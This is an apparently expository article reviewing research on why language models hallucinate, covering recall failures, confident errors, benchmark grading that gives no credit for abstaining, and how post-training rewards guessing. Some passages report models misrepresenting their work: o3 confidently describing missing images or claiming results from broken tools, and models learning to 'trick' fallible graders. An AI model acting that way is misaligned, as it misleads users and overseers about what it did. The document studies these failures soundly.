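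In a much smaller Qwen model, refusal depended more on the date in the question than on whether the model had the fact. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question of that kind names a year. It answered all 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor, and got about two-thirds of them wrong.

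Kazei then pushed the model's internal activity towards refusal just before it wrote its first token. The model's replies began in the style of a refusal, often with the word "As", but only about a third became real refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the internal activity produced real refusals at the same rate. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins, without changing which facts the model can retrieve.

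Kazei found no concentrated feature for making things up in Qwen3-1.7B. False answers may simply come from the model's ordinary answering process when it lacks the fact and nothing stops it from answering. The Karpathy example is consistent with this, although the two models have different defaults. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless something suppresses the refusal, while Qwen3-1.7B usually answers unless a cue triggers a refusal.

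### Judging whether an answer is available

A model can also be asked directly whether it knows something. In psychology, a feeling of knowing is a person's sense that an answer is in memory before they have retrieved it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use the term for a model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it can answer a question, without assuming that the model feels anything. They compute a score from the probabilities of the two words:

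$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A good score is high for questions the model then answers correctly and low for the others.

Fu and colleagues looked for where in the network this judgement forms by disrupting the name in a question, then restoring the original activity one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, the layers that best restored the judgement were about two-thirds of the way through. Earlier work using the same method on a different model located stored facts about a third of the way through. Fu and colleagues conclude that the judgement is separate from factual recall.

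Training could change what a model knows without updating its judgement of what it can answer. Researchers trained seven models on new facts, and all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six of them the yes-or-no score for whether the model could answer had a lower AUROC after training. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, close to chance. Some models more often judged that they couldn't answer questions they would have got right. The larger Qwen models more often judged that they could answer questions they got wrong.

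A separate test on trivia questions gave worse results. Ordinary training on new facts raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it had studied from 68% to 87%, but lowered its accuracy on other trivia questions from 67% to 55%. The AUROC fell to 0.46 on the studied questions and 0.52 on the others, so the model's judgement of whether it could answer a question was about as good as guessing. This kind of training adds facts without teaching the model which questions it can now answer. After training the seven models on new facts, the researchers trained them to make that judgement, and the AUROC rose above its original level in every model.

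A model's judgement of whether it can solve a problem also changes as it writes. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve mathematics problems, then showed it longer and longer portions of its own solution and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. The scores moved towards 0 or 1 as the portion grew. The researchers compared these scores with the model's final "yes" or "no", not with whether the solution was correct, so the experiment shows that the model's judgement became more definite but doesn't show whether it became more accurate.

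## Why do models get wrong what they have stored or could work out?

A model can store a fact and still give a wrong answer about it. Whether the model recalls the fact depends on how the question is asked and on which other answers compete with the correct one. Competition can also cause errors in inference, when the model follows a familiar pattern instead of reaching the conclusion that the facts support. These errors add to those caused by facts missing from the training text, and more training text alone may do little to prevent them.

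### Empty shelves and lost keys

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compare facts a model hasn't stored to empty shelves, and facts it has stored but can't retrieve to lost keys. To tell the two kinds of fact apart, they built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training text. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

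To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it continue. In another version, a direct question followed the passage. The model answered each version eight times without writing out any reasoning. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the answers to either version were right, leaving out abstentions and partial answers.

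To check whether the model could recall the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, in different wordings, and two asked the reverse, which band Paterson had helped form. The model had to answer all four correctly. It took this test once without reasoning and once with it.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled at once |
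|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because models sometimes reasoned their way to facts they seemed not to have stored. GPT-5.2 had stored 72% of the facts that it failed to recall even with reasoning. Compared with the smallest Gemma model, the largest had far fewer facts that it had not stored, but more that it had stored and could not recall.

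The scoring exaggerates the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six, independently. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to recall only 66%. In practice, a model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the distortion is smaller, but some of it must remain. The passage also supplies about 100 words of hints. Although the researchers removed answers that were easy to guess, the hints may let a model infer a fact it never stored. And Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so models will have stored a smaller share of the facts about obscure ones.

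The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the passage test detects something real. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall immediately, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

Reasoning helped the models trained to do it give the right answer more reliably. If it only made answers more varied, a right one would turn up now and then, but the models wouldn't become more consistent. Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason, did produce more occasional right answers but fewer reliable ones. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. A model asked where Oasis played their first show might write about the band's early days in Manchester, and that text may resemble the passages in which it learned about the Boardwalk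 club. But the model might instead infer that the Boardwalk was a likely venue, and the experiment can't fully separate retrieval from inference.

Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it immediately recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. The scoring also widens this gap, because a model has to pass four questions and a small drop on each becomes a large drop overall. Still, the result suggests how a model could invent a reference even when the real title appears several times in its training text. The model may be able to continue a passage that contains the title but fail to recall the title when asked about its author.

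Whether a model recalls a stored fact also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed it, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. The weakness disappeared when the models chose from four listed answers, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions in that format.

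Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have stored the association in both directions and fail only to retrieve it. But the result shows only that a model can confirm the link, which it could do using the original direction alone. Once "Love and Money" appears in the list, the model can look up what it has stored about that band and check whether Paterson played in it. It may still have no stored association that leads from Paterson's name to the band's.

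### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A few harmless sentences before a question can also make a model get it wrong when it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied this in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then asked the same questions after one of two introductions. In one, the user mentions a big school project and asks for help with the tricky parts. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass.

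The models got some of the questions wrong with these introductions. The researchers measured how certain each answer was in three ways: the probability of its first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the cutoff.

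The instruction-tuned models (those with post-training) were more certain of their wrong answers than the base models were. With the school-project introduction, about 20% of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

The Alice and Bob introduction presents Bob as the weaker student, so a model that continues the text may be writing the sort of mistake Bob would make. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it played a preschool student. Role-play is a less likely explanation for the errors with the school project introduction, where the user simply wants help. Many of the confident errors also occurred with both introductions. Of the questions that produced a confident error with either one, 18% to 36% did so with both, using first-token probability as the measure, compared with 3% to 13% for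 randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

These percentages show that a model can give a confident wrong answer even when it has the right one. They describe errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and don't measure how often users meet such errors. The errors were much rarer than right answers. They are semantic illusions in Kim and colleagues' sense, since a different wording corrects them.

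### How a wrong opening wins

An answer usually depends on a few tokens. An instruction-tuned model typically begins its response to a short trivia question with the answer itself, so the first token is decisive. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) calls this point the commitment step and examines how much probability the right answer has there.

The same answer can begin in several ways. If $S$ is the set of first tokens from all listed ways of writing the right answer $c^*$, and $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, then the total for the right answer is

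$$P_{\text{mass}}(c^*) = \sum_{v \in S} p_v .$$

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gives "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" (presumably the start of "Cathedral") 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Together with some rarer openings, these total 0.501, while "Mos", the start of "Moscow", has 0.312. Greedy decoding still picks "Mos", because it chooses the most probable single token and doesn't add up the different openings of the same answer.

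Plain sampling would pick one of the right openings about half the time. A lower temperature would make a right opening less likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and then rescales them, so the right openings together go from 1.6 times as probable as "Mos" to slightly less probable than it.

Yeom and colleagues call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer had a total of at least 0.2 at this step. They asked each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models 3,000 trivia questions, using greedy choice. Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of the errors, and the share rose with model size. The table gives the smallest and largest model of each family.

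| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Wrong from the first token | Right first token, wrong later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) | 372 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) | 663 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) | 317 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) | 610 |

### Adam Smith or Adam Levine?

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often answer wrongly when they know the right answer, but for most of these cases the evidence is too weak to support that. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model is about to write "Adam Levine", it gives "Adam" a high probability because of the singer, but the measure counts that probability toward the economist. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model starts correctly in this way and goes wrong later. Even the total of 0.501 for Saint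 Basil's may include some probability that belongs to Saint Petersburg.

The grading may also have counted some correct answers as errors, though the share is unknown. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, about 80% of the answers that started right but then went wrong matched a listed form of the right answer for at least two tokens. The paper's example is "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington". But the researchers graded answers by checking for a match with a listed form, and the usual version of that rule would accept "George Washington Carver" because it contains the right name. The rule can also reject a right answer whose wording isn't listed. Such an answer would often begin like a listed one, so it could be counted among these errors.

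In the clearer cases, which make up 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors, the first token matches no form of the right answer. Even in these cases, the right answer was usually not the most probable. For Qwen2.5 72B, the wrong first token was typically 1.65 times as probable as all the tokens that could begin the right answer combined. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 1.45 times as probable.

Saint Basil's is therefore an unusual example for a large assistant. Small models and base models are the main ones affected when the right answer's probability is split across several openings, since large instruction-tuned models put nearly all of it on one. When the researchers grouped openings by answer before choosing, they corrected 2.4% of the clear first-token failures in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B (about four answers) and 1.8% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B (about two). In the base versions,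 they corrected 5.7% and 6.7%, respectively.

A comparison within Qwen3.5 9B is weaker evidence against this than it first seems. Yeom and colleagues compared right answers and clear first-token failures for which the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. The most probable right opening had an average probability of 0.78 when the model answered correctly and 0.26 when it failed. They present this as a difference in how the probability was spread. But their appendix puts the average totals at about 0.79 and 0.26, so most of the difference is that the right answer had much less total probability when the model failed.

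The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is more reliable. In the clear first-token failures, the average probability of the winning wrong token rose with size among the instruction-tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In base models it stayed near 0.3 at most sizes. Post-training therefore seems to make large models assign higher probability to wrong tokens, which agrees with the results for Mistral.

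Instruction tuning doesn't seem to create commitment failures. They made up 42% of the errors of the base Qwen2.5 72B and 41% of those of its instruction-tuned version. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 40% and 47%. The direction of the difference depends on the cutoff, with both base models having the higher share at 0.1 and both instruction-tuned versions having it at 0.4.

### Familiar patterns in place of inference

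A model can also give a wrong answer because it is more probable than the right one, even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because pretraining rewards a model for producing probable text, they expected it to do better when the right answer is a probable sentence, even on tasks where probability should make no difference.

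In tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. It reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't.

Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder but has no common use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

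In another case, the researchers encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" by shifting each letter 12 places. GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The reply is fluent and similar in length, but it has little to do with the message. With the much more common shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly.

Those scores are from 2023 models. Written-out reasoning has since overcome some limits of this kind, such as DeepSeek-V3's trouble counting letters. In tests of models from early 2026, familiar associations still interfere with inference, though only rarely in some models.

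For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question names two candidates and gives a description that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

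The researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein had received the prize and whether Witten had. If a model answered both correctly but still chose Einstein, it had apparently failed to use facts it could recall. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers added profiles of both scientists to the prompt.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices with both facts right | Wrong with profiles supplied |
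|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 61% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.2% | 55% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 53% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 80% | 0% |

The models almost always chose correctly when given the profiles. They can make the comparison, so they must struggle to retrieve the deciding fact and apply it when given only the names.

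The fourth column probably overstates how often a model had both facts, because each check was a yes-or-no question that it could answer correctly by luck. At the low setting, Claude made 424 wrong choices after answering both checks correctly. It also got exactly one check right for 667 pairs of scientists. If its wrong answers on those pairs were random guesses, it would have guessed right about as often, and roughly 250 of the 424 could be cases in which it lacked a fact. The same calculation explains only about 16 of Gemini's 57 such errors at the low setting. The models therefore very probably had both facts in some of these cases, but fewer than the table suggests.

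Hu and colleagues found that a preference for famous names doesn't explain the models' errors. They scored fame using Wikipedia page views, page length and links, and Claude at the low setting chose wrongly less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one (17% of the time) than when it wasn't (34%). The researchers suspect that the errors come from narrower associations, such as a strong link between a scientist and a particular prize or university.

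They support this with a theorem. Let $\pi_s$ be the frequency in the training text of the association that leads to the wrong answer, the shortcut, and $\pi_*$ the frequency of the one that leads to the right answer. Under their assumptions,

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_*} .$$

The theory relies mainly on the assumption that once the prompt has named the candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative plausibility. The deciding fact then has no effect, and the model must fail whenever the shortcut is more common. Real models choose correctly most of the time, so the rest of the prompt clearly has an effect. A looser version lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each association by up to a factor $B$. The model then still takes the shortcut if it is more than $B^2$ times as common, or nine times when $B$ is 3. Hu and colleagues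 didn't measure any of these frequencies, and they describe their evidence as behavioural. The theory plausibly explains the errors, but they haven't shown that frequency causes them.

A second test posed 500 everyday choices in which the prompt contains the deciding information. They resemble the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there. In one test question, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and a model suggested walking over without the tractor. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose wrongly in 3.6% of the cases, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning in 36.4%.

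A lack of encyclopedic knowledge can't explain these errors, since anyone who knows what a drive belt does can work out that the tractor has to come along. The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers designed the questions to tempt models into the wrong choice. Gemini's lead on the scientist questions is also uncertain, since a Gemini model helped write them. More reasoning cut Claude's errors on those questions by about three-quarters but barely changed GPT-5.2's, so it doesn't reliably stop a model from following a familiar association.

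## Why does post-training reward confident guessing?

Post-training rewards confident guessing when it gives credit for right answers and scores "I don't know" no better than an error. A model then earns more reward on average by guessing than by abstaining, because some guesses are right. But post-training can also teach a model to abstain, so its effect depends on what developers reward at each stage.

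### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks use binary grading, in which a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is therefore never the best response, however unsure the model is. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guesses when unsure gets a higher score than a model with the same knowledge that abstains.

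Kalai and colleagues give a real comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above the newer model. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

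In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and HLE. They range from graduate-level science to software repair. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, so an abstention can earn some credit. But under its rubric, "I don't know" may still score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations.

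*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (November 2025) still lists eight of the nine as binary. It is unclear whether any has changed its scoring since. AA-Omniscience, launched the same month, subtracts wrong answers from right ones in its net score. But Kalai and colleagues had already argued that adding such tests isn't enough while the main leaderboards mostly count right answers.

### Confidence targets

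Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to existing benchmarks: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

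| Chance of being right | Binary grading | t = 0.5 (error costs 1) | t = 0.75 (error costs 3) | t = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for $t=0.75$ as 2. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay at any confidence above two-thirds.)

A benchmark could create the same incentive by giving $t$ points for abstaining and none for an error. Some school and university entrance exams have long done something similar. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, for example, have deducted marks for wrong answers.

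Unlike most earlier penalty schemes, the proposal states its confidence threshold in the question. If the penalty is unstated, a model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and different penalties would favour different models. If the threshold is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds it. An auditor could test whether a model does this by asking it the same questions with different thresholds and comparing its accuracy and error rates.

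A penalty discourages only answers that the model can recognize as doubtful. A model that is 95% confident in a false answer should still give it at all three thresholds.

### How rewards change a model's probabilities

A benchmark can affect models indirectly, when its scores influence which training methods developers choose. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code often bases its reward on the same kind of right-or-wrong check.

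Suppose the evidence available to a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), compared with 60% if it always answers A. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1. This improves accuracy but worsens calibration, because A is still right only 60% of the time.

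GPT-4 changed in this direction when it became less calibrated after reinforcement learning. The evidence is a pair of plots that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprinted. The plots cover only one model and one question format, and they don't show which part of the training caused the change.

In more recent tests of open models, described in the previous section, instruction-tuned versions tended to give their wrong answers higher probabilities than base versions did. But Şenol and colleagues' results for Claude 5 Sonnet show that post-training doesn't have to leave a model's stated confidence badly calibrated.

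### Raters who miss errors

Post-training also uses human preferences, and raters can't always check the answers they compare. Suppose one answer gives a definite reason why the invented botanist Ilse Vannerholt left research, and another says no record of the reason survives. A rater who notices nothing wrong may well choose the more informative answer.

If the guess has a probability $p$ of being right, and the rater catches a false guess with probability $d$ but otherwise prefers the definite answer, the guess wins with probability

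$$1-(1-p)d.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $d=0.5$, the guess wins 65% of the comparisons. The abstention wins most of them only if the rater catches more than about 71% of false guesses.

Evidence suggests that people miss factual errors. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), people and an AI grader with web access judged the same claims and agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the AI grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The system card also warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to "trick" fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

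People may also prefer answers for reasons other than accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of its launch announcement, acknowledges that making a model flatter users less can reduce their satisfaction. The preference pairs described earlier include a rejected admission of ignorance and a preferred answer that was false.

None of this isolates a preference for confident wording. A direct test would show raters true and false claims, each with and without a hedge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that models learn to maximize perceived confidence and fluency because these correlate with reward, but the harm it describes occurs only if the reward already favours confidence over accuracy.

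### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Example answers may encourage guessing too. If a human writer answers a question with a fact the model never learned, fine-tuning on that answer trains the model to state something it had no basis for. Many researchers suspected that this teaches a general habit of making things up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first had the base model answer each question 170 times, with varying prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and counted wrong answers to other questions as hallucinations.

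The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, it learned them and got more of the other questions wrong. A simple formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9+7.3K-8.3U,$$

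where $K$ and $U$ are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning unknown facts did slightly more harm than learning the same number of known ones did good. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, though the effect was smaller ($-3.0U$).

The researchers also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The table gives results for a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, converted here to shares of all test questions.

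| Training answer for unknown facts | Length of training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 passes | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 passes | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With the shorter training, the change produced about 7 fewer right answers in every 100 and about 35 fewer wrong ones. The wrong answers also no longer increased with longer training.

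### A habit of guessing, or damage to stored facts?

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a different explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, they argue that new facts interfere with similar ones the model has already stored. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

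In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

To find the cause, the researchers taught the model that made-up places were in particular countries. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, built from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. With codes, its accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts it learned.

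Partly realistic names had intermediate effects. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 as the model's internal representations of the names became more similar to those of real city names.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of each possible country $y$ for Milan by

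$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\;k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle.$$

Here $k$ is the list of numbers that represents a place, $u_y$ is the direction that raises the score of country $y$, $\bar u$ is the average of those directions weighted by the model's current prediction, and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The last factor measures how much the two places overlap. If it is large, learning about Bergadena also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A random code has little overlap with Milan, so it has little effect on that answer.

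The remedy they tested, self-distillation, fits this account. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained it on the new facts, penalizing it when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. With this method, performance on known facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

This is good evidence that interference causes the model to get known facts wrong. It is weaker evidence against a learned habit of guessing, because the experiments gave the model no reason to abstain and tested it on facts it had already stored. A habit could also be selective, so the model might learn to name a country for anything that looks like a city but not do the same for codes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned models' responses to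 unfamiliar questions resembled the responses to unfamiliar facts in their training examples. Both effects may be real, with interference damaging stored facts and imitation affecting how the model responds when it has no stored fact.

The damage may be modest in ordinary post-training. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started.

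### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers comes closest to reproducing the incentive of binary grading. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply earned 0, the same as an error, while a correct answer earned 1.

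They then tested the models on problems with essential information missing. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the problems before the training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models. One problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers but omits that the list starts at 1. The trained model assumed a list of 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after each kind of training.

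| Test | All problems answerable | 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Right on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% |
| Right on competition mathematics (AMC 2023) | 57% | 50% |

This supports the incentive account, because changing the reward changed the behaviour. Two of the other models responded similarly, but the smallest model barely changed on the mathematics problems until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

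Shi and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, even on factual questions. All the answerable questions were about mathematics, so a model that declined every factual question, including easy ones, would have done just as well.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" directly. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. (A later section covers training that rewards calibrated confidence.)

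Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *AbstentionBench*, giving 20 models more than 35,000 questions that lack an answer for many different reasons. In one, the model must work out how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. The researchers counted any response that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem as an abstention.

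Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the assistants they were built from. Developers had trained both on reasoning text from other models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A separate test comes closer to isolating it by using Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences mostly increased abstention, but the reinforcement learning with checkable rewards that followed reduced it.

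The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite final answer. When one of them, s1.1, reasoned for longer, it became more accurate on answerable questions but abstained on unanswerable ones no more often, and sometimes less often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward for definite answers is responsible, though they didn't test this by changing the reward.

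### Questions about missing images

OpenAI found the same behaviour when it removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. According to OpenAI, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

A model can earn marks on an ordinary benchmark by guessing. The Decoder describes a study in which models kept up to 99% of their usual accuracy on medical benchmarks without seeing the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outperformed both leading models and radiologists on the benchmark. The wording of a question can reveal a lot about the answer, and binary grading gives a correct guess the same mark as a correct answer based on the image.

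OpenAI attributes the improvement in GPT-5 to training it on partly or wholly impossible tasks, such as questions about a missing image or coding tasks without network access, and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The table compares o3 and gpt-5-thinking. The first three rows show how often a response misrepresented what the model had done or could do.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
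|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Abstained when appropriate (AbstentionBench) | 44% | 53% |

The large improvements came on tests that closely resembled the new training. On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions, gpt-5-thinking still failed to abstain in almost half the cases where it should have.

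### When post-training teaches refusal

The incentive account explains why guessing persists after post-training better than it explains where guessing comes from, since base models already guess before anyone has graded their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku guesses a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, when it is continuing a text, but declines to guess when a user asks. Post-training reduced guessing in that case, and the early stages of Tülu 3's training mostly did the same.

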